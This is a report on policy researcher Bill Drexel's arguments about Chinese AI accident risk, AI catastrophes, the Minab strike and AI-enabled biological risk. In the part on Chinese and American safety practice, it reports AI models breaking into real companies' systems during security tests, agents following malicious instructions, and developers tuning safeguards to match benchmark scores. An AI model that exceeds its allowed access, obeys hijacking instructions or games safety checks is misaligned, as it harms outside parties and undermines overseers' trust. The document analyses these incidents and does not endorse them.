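# Bill Drexel on Chinese AI risk, biosecurity and US-China AI competition

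## Drexel's career and his 2023 argument about AI accidents in China

Bill Drexel is an American policy researcher who writes about artificial intelligence, US relations with China and India, and technology in American strategy. In a 2023 essay with Hannah Kelley, he made his best-known argument, that a large AI accident is most likely to come from China. An AI accident here means serious, unintended harm caused by an AI system.

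Drexel studied at Yale, then took master's degrees at Cambridge and at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to CNAS's *Bill Drexel*, his staff page at the Center for a New American Security, he worked on Indo-Pacific affairs at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and on humanitarian innovation at the UN's International Organization for Migration. He also drove a rescue boat during Libya's migration crisis, helped with humanitarian data in wartime Ukraine, and did investigative research in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state keeps the Uyghur population under close surveillance. At CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, he covered technology and competition with China. By spring 2025 he had moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, where he is now a senior fellow. Hudson Institute's *Bill Drexel* lists his subjects as US-India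 relations, AI competition with China, and technology in grand strategy.

### The essay's four premises

Drexel and Kelley, both then at CNAS, published *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* in Foreign Affairs at the end of May 2023. ChatGPT, released six months earlier, had made the public aware of foundation models, the large AI models that underlie chatbots and that developers can adapt to many other tasks. Much of the debate that spring concerned superhuman machines and human extinction. Drexel and Kelley set those topics aside and wrote about nearer, more ordinary failures.

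Drexel and Kelley begin with Chernobyl. During the Cold War people feared the nuclear arms race, yet the era's worst nuclear catastrophe happened in 1986 at a power station in Soviet Ukraine. A flawed reactor design and a series of operator mistakes caused it, and the Soviet state's handling of the crisis made it worse. They see a similar blind spot in AI, where autonomous weapons and machine-speed war draw more attention than engineers' mistakes.

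The 2023 argument about AI accidents in China rests on four premises: AI accidents can do harm on a large scale, Chinese censorship keeps the country from learning from accidents, a challenger in a technology race accepts more risk than the incumbent, and Chinese officials who hide bad news turn accidents into disasters.

Drexel and Kelley illustrate the scale of the harm mostly with examples from older or related technology. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading temporarily wiped a trillion dollars off stock values within minutes. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, infected computers around the world. In 2022, drug researchers used AI to come up with 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in less than six hours. Only the flash crash was strictly an accident, and it happened in American markets. NotPetya was a deliberate attack, and the drug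 researchers ran their search on purpose. The examples support a narrower claim, that fast, connected software can spread harm further than its makers intended before anyone can step in. Drexel and Kelley grant that China's AI drive "has not yet produced any crises".

Drexel sorted the dangers a little differently when Joe Webster, editor of the China-Russia Report newsletter, questioned both authors for *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. He named three "buckets": dangerous new capabilities, technical failures such as a weapon mistaking a school for a bunker, and the hazards of building AI into complex systems that people then depend on too much. (He extended the scheme to four dimensions in a 2024 primer with Caleb Withers.)

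The premise about censorship is the most original of the four. Drexel and Kelley argue that in the United States, the press reports disasters, the public demands change, and safety rules follow. They cite the train carrying toxic chemicals that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023; within months, state legislators were working on new rules. In China, the ruling Communist Party suppresses news of badly handled disasters and falsifies death tolls. The result, which Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia", is that the public cannot demand change, nothing forces the government to learn, and business owners, who seldom have to answer for mistakes, take risks with safety.

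Drexel and Kelley illustrate this with the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, after which the authorities buried the wreckage. Yet the Chinese public did learn of the crash, as it learned of the toxic toothpaste of 2007 and the poisoned infant formula of 2008, which the essay also cites. Drexel and Kelley respond that such outcries produced scapegoats and loud promises but had little effect on public safety, and that the media have since become far less free under Xi Jinping. Their response depends heavily on the claim of "little effect", but they give no accident rates from before and after the outcries to support it.

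They cite survey figures for the attitude that disaster amnesia is supposed to produce. Only 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 78% of Chinese, the highest share of any country in the poll. The figures come from Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*, a survey of adults in 28 countries in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Ipsos asked whether "products and services" using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, which is a question more about consumer goods than about dangerous research. It also cautioned, in *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022), that its online sample in mainland China was more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

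The gap between the countries remains large even with those caveats, but Drexel and Kelley's explanation for it is weaker. They attribute Chinese optimism to the suppression of bad news, though economic growth alone could account for much of it. In the same survey, 76% of Saudis gave the same answer as 78% of Chinese respondents, and optimism was also high in India and in all six Latin American countries that Ipsos surveyed. Averaged over 13 areas of life, at least 70% of people in each of those countries expected AI to make things better. Several of them have a much freer press than China. Ipsos saw a divide between emerging and high-income countries, and Drexel and Kelley partly acknowledge this when they observe that China escaped poverty during fast technological change, so people there equate science with national progress.

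Kelley put less weight on the poll when Webster asked why the danger was greatest in China. She said that optimism did not by itself make the country more dangerous, and that she worried about the forces behind it. One was a loose safety culture, meaning the habits and incentives that decide how seriously an organization or a country treats hazards, whatever its written rules. Drexel said America had entered its "Black Mirror phase" with technology, after the dystopian television series, while China was still in its "Star Trek phase". Safety culture would matter most inside AI laboratories, where the evidence is uneven. The essay mentions surveys in which American AI engineers appear at least as cautious as the public, but for Chinese engineers it has only a remark by the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee that Beijing tolerates risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

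Drexel and Kelley's premise about the AI race builds on the common worry that competition will push every competitor to cut corners on safety. They argue that this pressure is greater on an ambitious challenger, which gambles to close the gap, than on an incumbent with a lead to protect. China aimed to become the world's premier center of AI innovation by 2030 and was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on the sector. In 2021 it already accounted for nearly 30% of citations in AI journals, twice the American share.

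Drexel and Kelley cite three precedents for haste that ended badly: the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to collectivize farms and multiply steel output, in which some 30 million people starved; the one-child policy; and China's rush into commercial satellite launches in the 1990s, which led to a rocket hitting a town in 1996. Only the launch business resembles a latecomer's entry into a high-technology market. Drexel and Kelley give no matching list of accidents by incumbents, which they would need to support a claim about relative appetite for risk. Later they acknowledge that the United States also "confronts a high risk of costly failures" because it pioneers new capabilities.

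The fourth premise has the best evidence. Containing an accident depends on spotting anomalies early, and Chinese officials who report anomalies to their superiors risk their positions. In the 1990s, at least a million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the early reports for years, and many of these officials were later promoted. The government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months. The virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. Beijing then spent $850 million on public health mechanisms meant to prevent a repeat. Wuhan recorded its first COVID-19 case in December 2019, but China did not acknowledge the risk of human-to-human transmission until January 20, 2020. By then, seven million people had traveled out of the city.

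This sequence is persuasive because the same incentive produced the same delay three times, the third time despite an expensive reform designed to prevent it. But all three cases are epidemics, in which local officials controlled the early information. With AI, a company's engineers or foreign users of the same model might be the first to know, and an official in Beijing might have less to suppress. The premise also concerns only how bad an accident becomes once it has begun. The claim that accidents are more likely rests on disaster amnesia and the race, for which the evidence is weaker.

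### Two objections, and the advice

Drexel and Kelley anticipate the objection that China has been more willing than the United States to regulate AI. They answer that much of Beijing's AI law, like its internet law, aims only to keep companies obedient to the government and able to compete with Western firms, and to suppress information that threatens the regime. Later research supports part of this. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) identify control and growth as the two imperatives behind Chinese AI policy since 2017, and say the balance between them shifts with China's view of its own technological and economic position.

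Later events support the word "only" less well. A year after the essay, Sheehan (2024) found in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it remained entangled with geopolitical competition and technological advance. By mid-2025 China had the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence pivotal for the governance of China's most advanced AI, but add that it faces substantial challenges at home. In 2023 Kelley had wondered whether Beijing's support for international standards was for show, which is still a fair question. Drexel had told Webster that year that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed "somewhat peripheral", a description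 that no longer fits people who have since founded a national institute.

The other objection is that China trails the United States in the most sophisticated AI, and that the most sophisticated systems are the riskiest. Drexel and Kelley reply that a follower can reach dangerous capabilities without inventing them. Companies can steal, copy or clone an advanced model and alter it, perhaps removing its safety features, and people who tinker with existing models can find abilities that the original developers never expected. The essay gives the example of combining several models into a system better able to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. This answers the claim that a country behind in AI is safe, but it is a weaker argument about China in particular, because anyone with a copy of a model can tinker with it. To tie the argument to China, Drexel and Kelley generalize that its technology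 sector has a talent for adapting other people's inventions.

Drexel and Kelley recommend that government and industry restrict the flow to China of AI research that is easy to turn into weapons, including through joint ventures and Chinese investment. They want American diplomats to press for global safety standards, and American companies and the US government to strengthen their own safety work. They also say the United States should work with other countries to monitor advanced AI laboratories around the world for safety problems and plan for failures that cross borders. The United States already monitors Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space launches in this way.

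In the interview with Webster, Drexel doubted that China would follow international norms without solid verification, so he emphasized monitoring. He also endorsed US export controls on chips, which restrict sales abroad and are meant to limit China's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

### Ding and Li's answer from aviation and nuclear power

This argument assumes that China's past accidents are a guide to its future ones with AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Dennis Li examine that assumption in *Reputation Collectives* (2026), which quotes the 2023 essay and contrasts it with China's record in civil aviation and nuclear power. In 2023, Drexel had cited Ding's survey of Chinese writing on AI safety as evidence of how marginal such writing was.

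Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports AI research, that the project grew out of a puzzle about why China had achieved "a remarkable safety record" in high-risk fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The essay's premises would predict trouble in these fields because the technology is complex, China came to it late and expanded fast, and the censors who handled Wenzhou would also handle a reactor accident. For nuclear power, Ding and Li use data from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which reactor operators founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl, the disaster that opens Drexel and Kelley's essay. The association's members review the safety of one another's plants, and Ding and Li credit it with keeping Chinese reactors safe.

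Their explanation is peer pressure through international industry associations. Companies in a hazardous industry share a reputation. A reactor accident in one country turns voters and governments against reactors elsewhere, as when Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Foreign operators therefore have a stake in Chinese safety, and an association lets them act on it by comparing performance, visiting plants and pressing weak members to improve. Chinese operators need the good opinion of their peers, so this pressure can work without a free press or an angry public in China.

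The disaster amnesia argument assumes that a country learns about safety mainly from its own disasters and through its own media. Fukushima is a useful test of this assumption because the accident happened abroad, in a democracy. In *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima*, Lam, Cheung and colleagues analyzed Chinese newspaper coverage of nuclear energy and reviewed the country's safety performance and governance. They found that the Chinese government's concern about nuclear accidents surged. Greater concern doesn't by itself make reactors safer, but China did learn something from a foreign accident. One of the essay's own examples is similar. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies and was at first praised in China, until outrage abroad made the government turn against him.

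Ding and Li's account is compatible with much of Drexel and Kelley's argument. China's safety record in aviation and nuclear power is puzzling only if one already expects its domestic institutions to do badly, and Ding and Li attribute that record mainly to pressure from abroad. Their explanation gives no reassurance about industries where foreign peers have no influence, such as those behind the essay's cases of tainted formula and contaminated blood. The historical record then looks more like a split between sectors than a single national trait, which raises the question of which side AI falls on.

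On present evidence, AI only partly meets the conditions of Ding and Li's mechanism. AI companies share a reputation up to a point, because a catastrophe at one would lead legislators to crack down on all of them. But a smaller failure can benefit a company's rivals, since customers can switch to another model in an afternoon. AI developers sell to the same buyers worldwide and guard their methods, whereas reactor operators rarely compete for the same customers and so can more easily let foreign colleagues into the control room. Reactor inspectors can also track unplanned shutdowns and radiation doses, but AI has no equally settled measure of a near miss.

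The associations are young. In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published voluntary safety commitments signed by 17 major Chinese AI companies. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, such commitments largely mirror what companies elsewhere have promised, so norms are spreading between countries. But the alliance is part of a Chinese state research institute, and a promise made to it is very different from an inspection by foreign competitors with something to lose.

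If Ding and Li are right, some of the essay's advice works against the rest. Global safety standards would help build a community that polices its members. Restrictions on research exchange and joint ventures may keep dangerous knowledge out of China, but they also reduce the professional contacts through which peers exert pressure. Drexel and Kelley did not weigh that drawback, and they had little reason to in 2023, when AI developers had no international association comparable to the reactor operators' body.

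Their call for contingency plans is closer to being put into practice, though in a more cooperative form than the monitoring they had in mind. In November 2026, the US and Chinese governments were moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for communicating about incidents, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* discusses. Such a channel is useful in an accident only if someone in China reports the bad news early, and an $850 million reform after SARS failed to ensure that.

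## The 2024 primer on AI catastrophes

A year after the Foreign Affairs essay, Drexel returned to large AI accidents in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS primer for national security officials that he wrote with Caleb Withers, a research associate at the think tank. The essay was about China, but the primer covers AI catastrophes in general, and its claim about China is one of several findings. Drexel and Withers thought officials were overlooking these dangers because the public debate had split into two camps, one arguing about harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and the other about whether AI might end humanity.

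### Catastrophe and extinction

Drexel and Withers sort crises by how well a state can respond to them. An emergency requires a local response and a disaster requires a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, but at first the state cannot manage it or manages it badly, and the losses of life or wealth are large. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

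On this scale, the same accident can be a disaster in a capable country and a catastrophe in a fragile one, or in a capable one whose officials mishandle the response. Drexel and Withers cite China's record of mismanaging crises as a reason to expect catastrophes there. This conclusion follows partly from the definition of a catastrophe, because a state that handles crises badly will have more catastrophes than other states even if it has no more accidents.

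Drexel and Withers want security officials to concentrate on catastrophes because these are less speculative than extinction and because the AI capabilities that could cause them are closer. Many are also versions of dangers that the US government already plans for, such as biological attack, nuclear escalation and financial meltdown. CNAS (2024) added in its press release that catastrophic risks are more likely than existential ones. This is nearly true by definition, since anything that overwhelms every state also overwhelms one. A reader who worries most about extinction could accept the point and still disagree about priorities, because even a small chance of extinction may matter more than a larger chance of a disaster from which people recover.

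### The four dimensions of AI safety

Drexel and Withers keep the three categories from Drexel's 2023 interview (new capabilities, technical failures and integration into complex systems) and add a fourth, the conditions in which people develop AI. They decline to predict which catastrophes are most likely, since that depends on where people use AI.

New capabilities are dangerous when they let people carry out harmful acts they could not manage before. Developers do not always know what their models can do. Emergent capabilities appear unplanned as models grow, and latent capabilities go unnoticed in a finished model until a user finds the right prompt or attaches the right tool. A single round of testing before release is therefore unreliable.

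Technical failures include specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and poor robustness, in which a system works in familiar conditions but fails in others. The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the US military uses to combine intelligence and plan strikes, is an example of poor robustness. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Such a drop is less dangerous if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence falls along with its accuracy, because operators then know when to distrust it.

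Integration can cause accidents even when the software does what its makers intended. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. This bias weakens the common safeguard of requiring a human to approve each decision. A related hazard is tight coupling, a term from Charles Perrow's work on accidents for systems whose parts depend so closely on one another that a fault in one can spread before anyone steps in. The flash crash of 2010 is a good financial example. An article in *Reason* applies Perrow's criteria to AI, which he did not discuss, and groups AI systems with nuclear power plants and space missions.

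After an accident of this kind, people often disagree about whether to blame the machine or its operators. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how the destroyer USS John McCain struck an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, and the Navy's review criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

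The conditions of development include commercial and geopolitical pressure to move fast, low spending on safety research, and deficient safety cultures. In a deficient safety culture, engineers have little reason to report the faults they notice, and managers have little reason to delay a product over them. Drexel and Withers also list "engineering memory life cycles", in which a profession becomes less cautious as the people who remember its last big failure retire.

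The primer contains much of the case against China. Drexel and Withers call the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject. They give largely the same reasons as the 2023 essay and draw on much of the same history, although they acknowledge early signs of concern about AI safety in China.

The recommendations are milder than that claim might suggest. Drexel and Withers ask companies, officials and journalists to stop using "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They want federal agencies to study the use of AI in high-risk fields such as finance and nuclear command, and they want better testing of foundation models. They also want the United States to prepare for AI catastrophes abroad that could reach it, and to work with allies on international safeguards. The proposal to prepare for catastrophes abroad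 follows most directly from the China finding, but it does not mention China. The five proposals also leave out the essay's advice to restrict the flow of AI research to China, and put more weight on American resilience.

The call for better testing has had mixed results. In March 2025, amid reports that the US government planned to dismantle its AI Safety Institute, CNAS (2025) published a commentary that applied the Chernobyl comparison to the United States. It warned that one large AI disaster could set back American AI as accidents had set back nuclear power. The institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Red Lines*, a CNAS study of the risks from Chinese AI (Remler, 2026), describes CAISI's budget as modest and its testing of Chinese models as ad hoc.

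### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission attributed the strike to the United States, put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The death toll alone would not make the strike a catastrophe on the primer's scale, but it is similar enough to Drexel's 2023 example of a weapon mistaking a school for a bunker to test the four dimensions.

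The cause is unsettled. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September).

Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then proposed which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Compiling target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check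 whether targets were legitimate.

Drexel had offered the school and the bunker as an example of technical failure, but Minab doesn't fit that example well. By most accounts, no image-recognition program mistook the school for a military building. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg's sources, says that American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note was in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. If this account is right, Maven's weak scores at recognizing objects had little to do with the strike.

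Reports also differ on which AI was involved. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, says a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting targets.

Integration explains more. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, which would be automation bias. The process also looks tightly coupled, since an error in one database could lead to a recommendation, an approval and a missile launch with few chances for anyone to catch it. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but automation bias could still have played a part because it influences the person who decides.

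Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who reject this reading. Human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, so an entirely human process could have made the same mistake. The usual answer to this serious objection is that a slower process leaves time to compare new satellite images with old ones, and the newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance. But the earlier reviews took place without the pressure of a war, and they missed the error too. AI may have made an existing mistake harder to catch without having caused it.

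The conditions that mattered at Minab were mostly in the organization using the software. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review lists reduced civilian-harm staffing as a contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and reliance on Maven. The primer's fourth dimension, which stresses how people develop AI, captures this only partly. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, connected AI's development to its military users when he told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

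The Minab case both weakens and supports Drexel's comparison of the two countries. He faults China for haste, thin safety staffing and official silence, and here the US military showed all three. Bloomberg also reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the findings until after the November elections. Yet American newspapers uncovered the database error and the staff cuts within months, and a member of Congress pressed the defense secretary for a release date. Drexel and Kelley said open societies learn from disasters through this kind of scrutiny, though there is no sign yet that the military has changed its procedures.

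### Chinese and American safety practice

No AI catastrophe on the primer's scale has happened yet, so evidence for the China claim has to come from smaller failures and from how carefully developers work. Some of the most serious failures of 2026 were American. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic discussed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

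These incidents strengthen the objection, raised against the 2023 essay, that the most advanced systems are the riskiest and are mostly American. They also show American companies acknowledging failures in public, a habit Drexel finds missing in China.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is a counterexample to the idea that a challenger in a race will accept more risk. It removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A company that cared only about catching up would not have given up those points. The new model is still far better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33%. Moonshot has also published the new model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model,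 as Sebastian Raschka noted in December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Anyone can download the model and train it further.

The evidence on disclosure favors Drexel and Withers. Remler examined seven leading Chinese developers and found that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu say little or nothing about how they secure their models, while American competitors describe their attempts to break their own. No technical paper for a Chinese model mentions tests for biological risks, although Chinese regulations nominally require such safeguards.

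Safety measures have also been unstable from one model to the next. After Tencent and ByteDance moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, refusal rates for harmful biology questions on one benchmark fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. Remler infers that developers add safety measures to match published scores. The recovery also suggests that outside scrutiny can change how Chinese companies behave, which fits Ding and Li's account of peer pressure in aviation and nuclear power.

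CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American ones to follow malicious instructions, for example by sending phishing emails. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics that the Communist Party probably considers sensitive. Remler suggests that some of the political slant in Chinese models may have arisen unintentionally from their training data. If that also explains the flawed code, Chinese censorship would be causing technical failures that nobody intended.

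Most of the findings in *Red Lines*, however, concern how easily someone could misuse or hijack a Chinese model, which is a different danger from an accident. Remler largely sets aside uncontrolled behavior by AI systems because it may not be unique to China, yet that is the kind of failure Anthropic, Meta and Google reported. Several results also come from DeepSeek-R1, a January 2025 model, and may not hold for the Chinese models of late 2026.

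China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes does little to fill the gap in testing. Singer and colleagues found that the association, launched in February 2025, mainly represents China abroad and does not test advanced models itself. Some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and their tests include whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

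Singer and Sheehan trace swings between control and growth in Chinese AI policy, and these give some support to the idea that falling behind makes a country less cautious. In April 2023, months after ChatGPT had shown how far China trailed, regulators proposed making AI developers guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules that July were softer. But these rules were largely about controlling information, so loosening them is only weak evidence that Beijing would also tolerate a higher risk of catastrophe.

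On this evidence, leading Chinese developers disclose less than their American rivals, and at least some of the Chinese models are easier to misuse. The evidence does not establish that China is more likely to cause a catastrophe by accident.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

Comparing countries by their public counts of AI incidents can mislead, because those counts depend on disclosure as well as on safety. Suppose one country has 20 incidents and half become public, while another has 40 and a tenth become public. The public count would be ten for the first country and four for the second, although the second had twice as many incidents.

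The share is probably lower in China. Drexel describes censorship there, and Remler notes that a 2021 rule requires Chinese organizations to report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly. The American record also has gaps. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson says the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

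Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries of press coverage. The Minab strike appears in it at least twice, in March under OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) and in April under OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026). Adding up the entries would therefore count one strike as two American incidents. The March entry also gives more than 175 deaths, well above the UN mission's figure.

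A shortage of Chinese reports is hard to interpret, because it could result from either the disaster amnesia Drexel describes or a safe industry. Identical tests on both countries' models, like CAISI's, avoid this problem. Comparing failures outside China would also help, because Chinese censors have much less control over the news there. Chinese models already run in many foreign products, and Remler reports that the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have used models from Zhipu. A count of failures per use abroad would be fairer than a national total, but it would still miss accidents inside Chinese laboratories and the Chinese military, where a poor safety culture could do the most damage.

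## The 2024 report on AI and biological weapons

Two months after the primer, Drexel and Withers published a separate study of biological attack, one of the dangers they expected AI to change. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) applies the primer's four dimensions of AI safety to biology. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had told Congress of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large biological attack. Drexel and Withers aimed to judge whether such warnings were true.

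### Biological risk before AI

Drexel and Withers think policymakers have underrated the risk of accidents in legitimate research. High-risk laboratories continue to multiply and dangerous incidents are becoming more frequent, and one may have started the COVID-19 pandemic.

States are another source of risk. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program, and the US State Department has expressed concern about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. But a government that releases a disease cannot easily control where it spreads, and its own soldiers and citizens may catch it. Drexel and Withers therefore considered a large attack by a state unlikely in the near term.

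Terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone individuals have repeatedly tried to use biological weapons, but the difficulty of the work has limited their success. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero.

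Experts disagree about how long that difficulty will keep protecting people. According to Drexel and Withers, one camp argues that making, storing and spreading a biological weapon can go wrong at many more points than most people realize, and that decades of warnings have not come true. The more pessimistic camp cites experiments in which researchers built powerful viruses from commercially available materials. Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, also told the Senate in 2023 that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving nonstate groups. Neither camp's evidence is decisive, because the lack of attacks may be due as much to a lack of intent as to a lack of skill, and what trained scientists can do in a laboratory is weak evidence of what an amateur could do.

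Drexel invited both sides to a panel on the report in August 2024, which Axios covered in *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024). Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, said that producing biological weapons was "very complex, very complicated" and that researchers should establish what biological AI models can do before governments regulate them. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also wanted better measurement but was unwilling to wait for it. She worried more about the next generation of models, and she and her co-authors wanted governments to evaluate the most worrying ones before release.

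### Why AI's effect looked marginal in 2024

Drexel and Withers took a position between the camps. They thought AI could in theory make biological catastrophes much more likely and more destructive, but judged its effect so far to be "marginal". They relied partly on early attempts to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a dangerous task with an AI tool than without it. Two of the studies they cited, both published in January 2024, compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet.

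In the RAND study, Mouton and colleagues asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan. Each of the four scenarios had one team limited to the internet and two teams that also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then rated how feasible the plans were on a nine-point scale. Plans written with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan in either group was good enough to carry out.

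OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Participants answered written questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two differences are not directly comparable because only the experts had a special version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions.

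These results are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. RAND compared eight teams with four, and differences in the teams' skills seem to have mattered more than the chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged that its 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. Both studies also tested only work on paper. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) objected that RAND had tested only whether chatbots helped with planning, yet announced that they "do not increase the risk" of an attack. A chatbot that doesn't improve a plan might still help someone whose experiment has failed.

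"Marginal" was still a reasonable summary of what researchers had measured by August 2024, but they had tested models from 2023, and Drexel and Withers expected the next models to be more useful.

### Four capabilities to watch

Drexel and Withers called it "a fool's errand" to predict exactly how and when the risk would grow. They named four capabilities for policymakers to monitor instead.

One concern is that foundation models could give effective instructions for advanced experiments. This would mostly help nonstate actors, who lack expert colleagues to consult. Drexel and Withers were particularly worried about troubleshooting. Developing a biological agent takes repeated rounds of design and testing, and a model that can explain why a round failed makes the next one quicker. Their most pressing AI-related concern was that nonstate actors could acquire biological agents faster, though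 they stressed that these actors would still face other serious obstacles.

Laboratory automation could also help the same people. A cloud lab is a company that runs experiments for remote customers, often with robots. Its customers need little tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from a text. Most, but not all, cloud labs screen orders for malicious activity. Automation adds a risk of accidents too, because automated labs could fail as other complex automated systems have.

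The third capability comes from research into how genes make some people more susceptible to an infectious disease. This research could improve treatment, but in theory it could also help someone aim a weapon at a particular population. States would gain the most, because a weapon that spared their own people would remove their main reason for not using one. Drexel and Withers called such a weapon speculative and noted that scientists may never overcome the technical obstacles.

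Precision engineering of viruses, the last of the four, could produce pathogens that spread more easily or kill more of the people they infect. It would first benefit advanced actors, such as states with strong scientific programs, whereas better instructions and automated laboratories would enable more people to attempt an attack.

### The recommendations and China's biotechnology sector

Drexel and Withers made five recommendations:

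- Strengthen screening by cloud labs and by gene-synthesis companies, which manufacture DNA to order.
- Test foundation models regularly and rigorously for abilities relevant to every stage of a biological weapon's development and use.
- Invest in technical safeguards, such as better guardrails on models that people use through the cloud and methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge.
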